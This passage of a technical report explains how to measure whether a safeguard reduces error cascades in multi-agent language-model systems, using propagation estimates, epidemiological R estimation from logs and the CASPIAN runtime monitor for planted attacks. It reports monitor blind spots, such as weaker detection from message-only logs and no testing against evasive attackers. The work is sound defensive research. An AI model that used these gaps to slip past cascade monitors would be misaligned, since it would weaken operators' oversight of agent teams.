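Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran teams of agents on the same questions with and without planted errors, using six team layouts and three Qwen language models. Another model scored how much each error had changed what an agent received and what it produced. The researchers used these scores to estimate how much of an error each agent passes on, then combined the estimates along the routes that messages take. For example, if one agent passes on 60% of an error and the next passes on 50%, then 30% reaches the end.

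The predictions ranked the test conditions well, with an average correlation of 0.84 between the predicted and measured rankings, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that ignored the agents in between. But the predicted effect sizes were off by 0.22–0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the simpler method's 0.25–0.26. If the true effect of an error were 0.5, a 20% cut would change it by 0.1, less than half the average mistake in the predictions. Some of that mistake might cancel out if testers measured the same system before and after a change, but Yu and colleagues did not examine this.

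Test results depend heavily on where the testers plant a tracer. Errors that reached only one agent lowered the accuracy of final answers by about 2–4 percentage points on average, while errors in material that all the agents read lowered it by 16–27 points. A company that gave tracers to only one agent at a time would therefore miss most of the harm from a faulty shared source. Agents may also treat a harmless codeword differently from a plausible false claim, and a tracer left in shared memory could affect later tests.

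A company can also use records of past runs. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses such records to estimate each agent's chance of error, letting messages from correct and incorrect agents affect that chance differently. In most tests, its method distinguished likely errors from unlikely ones better than earlier methods did. This could help a company choose which agent to protect, but a method can rank risks correctly without measuring them accurately enough to confirm a 20% fall in risk.

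### Comparing groups that cannot reach each other

A company could give the safeguard to half its agents and compare them with the other half, but the comparison can be badly wrong if the two halves exchange messages.

If five of the ten companies in the earlier network with an R of 2 use the check that stops 60% of harmful messages, and apply it to outgoing messages, a large cascade reaches 51% of agents in both halves. The check therefore appears to do nothing. If the five companies check incoming messages instead, a large cascade reaches 30% of their agents and 59% of agents in the other companies. If the check were instead tested on two large, separate networks, there would be no large cascades in the network that used it everywhere, while large cascades would reach 80% of agents in the network without it.

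The groups have to be truly separate. OpenAI's sandboxes were not, because they shared a software store. Groups that use the same model provider can also fail together in an outage. Separating the groups may itself lower R by removing contacts, in which case the test would measure a safer system than the one the company runs.

Agents within a group also tend to fail together, so 1,000 agents provide much less information than 1,000 independent trials. If *ρ* is the correlation between the failures of two agents in the same group, a group of *n* agents is worth about

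*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 20. Adding more groups helps far more than adding agents to the existing ones.

### Estimating R from logs

When R is below 1, a company can estimate it from the sizes of finished cascades. Every failure except the seeds has a failure that caused it, so the average number of failures each one causes is

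R = 1 − (number of cascades / total number of failures).

If 100 cascades contain 143 failures, R is about 0.30.

Epidemiologists also estimate R from outbreak sizes for diseases that spread only briefly among people. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, did this for monkeypox cases from the 1980s and got an R of 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.42. Tracing who had infected whom gave the same estimate and interval. A company may therefore learn more about R from the sizes of many cascades than from tracing a few in detail. But a 20% cut would lower an R of 0.30 to 0.24, which is still inside the 95% interval.

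Missing data can bias the estimate either way:

- If the log misses failures at random, cascades look smaller than they are and R comes out too low.
- If staff investigate only the incidents they notice, they find most of the large cascades and miss many small ones, so R comes out too high.
- If two agents make the same mistake independently and the company takes one for the cause of the other, R also comes out too high. This is a particular danger with agents that run on the same model.

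Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found their estimates fairly robust when at least 80% of cases were observed. Some cascades may also still be growing when the data end, and *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* adjusts the calculation for this.

If R may be above 1, cascades may not end on their own, so a company can instead estimate R early in a cascade, while most agents are unaffected, by counting the failures that each failing session directly causes. Suppose 144 sessions read the output of 60 failing sessions, and 72 of the 144 adopt the error. R is then 72/60, or 1.2. If the number of failures each session causes follows a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval is about 0.92 to 1.48. If failures spread as unevenly as monkeypox did, the interval widens to about 0.6 to 1.8.

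Ignoring this unevenness can make a change appear where there is none. When Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith simulated data with no change in R, an analysis that assumed too little unevenness reported a change 10–16% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The company also needs more data when spread is uneven. Detecting a fall in R from 1.2 to 0.96 takes about 290 failing sessions before and after the safeguard with Poisson spread, and about 1,270 with spread as uneven as that of monkeypox.

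Uncertainty about R matters most when R is near 1, because a small error there greatly changes the predicted average cascade size. With 100 finished cascades and an estimated R of 0.30, the interval is about 0.21 to 0.39, and the average cascade has between 1.3 and 1.6 failures. With an estimated R of 0.95, the interval is narrower, about 0.91 to 0.99, but the average cascade could have between 11 and 100 failures.

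### Tracing cascades while they run

To count the failures that each agent causes, a company has to know which agents influenced which. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that estimates these influences during a run. After each turn, the program measures how much one agent's activity helps predict another's behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own past predicts. It uses messages, shared memory, tool use and technical data such as errors and response times.

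CASPIAN puts these estimates into a matrix and calculates its two largest singular values, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. In normal work, one pattern is much stronger than the other. The program flags a possible cascade when influence grows and the second pattern catches up with the first. It then looks for further evidence, such as influence spreading through several channels at once, before raising an alarm.

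In 2,908 recorded runs, most of them with planted attacks, CASPIAN detected 79% of attacks at a setting that gives false alarms in 5% of harmless runs. It raised an alarm within five turns in 74% of attacks. In AutoGen teams it detected 87%, compared with 71% for a language model that read the whole record afterwards. Using messages alone lowered CASPIAN's overall detection rate to 61%, so a company that logs only the messages between agents would miss many cascades.

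Alarm counts are still a poor way to measure a weak intervention's effect. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a cascade and a company makes 100,000 runs. CASPIAN would detect about 79 of the 100 cascades and raise about 5,000 false alarms. If a safeguard then prevented a fifth of the cascades, the expected number of alarms would fall by 16, but the false alarm count typically varies by about 70 by chance. The company would have to check the alarms and count only the confirmed cascades.

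CASPIAN also identifies the agent where a cascade started. It was right in 73–86% of the successful attacks, depending on the benchmark and framework. It measures influence by prediction, so when two agents read the same false document, one may still appear to have misled the other. Venkatesh and colleagues have not tested it against attackers who try to avoid detection.

### A procedure for testing a safeguard

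1. Name the outcome, including the period and the size of loss that counts as serious.
2. Identify the structure: whether harm requires every step to succeed, whether one failure is enough, or whether failures spread through messages or overload.
3. Estimate the distance from saturation or from a threshold, with a range of uncertainty. If the company expects ten serious events in the period, the chance of at least one will hardly change. If failures spread, multiply both ends of the interval for R by 0.8 and see whether 1 still lies between them.
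4. Test the quantity that the safeguard acts on, using the same method and conditions before and after. Then calculate the outcome for the whole range of uncertainty.

Suppose a company that wants to prevent large cascades estimates from its logs that R is 1.2, as in the earlier example, with an interval of 0.92 to 1.48. It runs 380 trials with a new filter and 380 without, and finds that the filter lowers the chance of adopting an error from 50% to 40%. With the filter, the interval for R is about 0.74 to 1.18. The company has good evidence that the filter works at the individual step but does not know whether large cascades can still occur. More trials of the filter would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 60 sessions in the logs.
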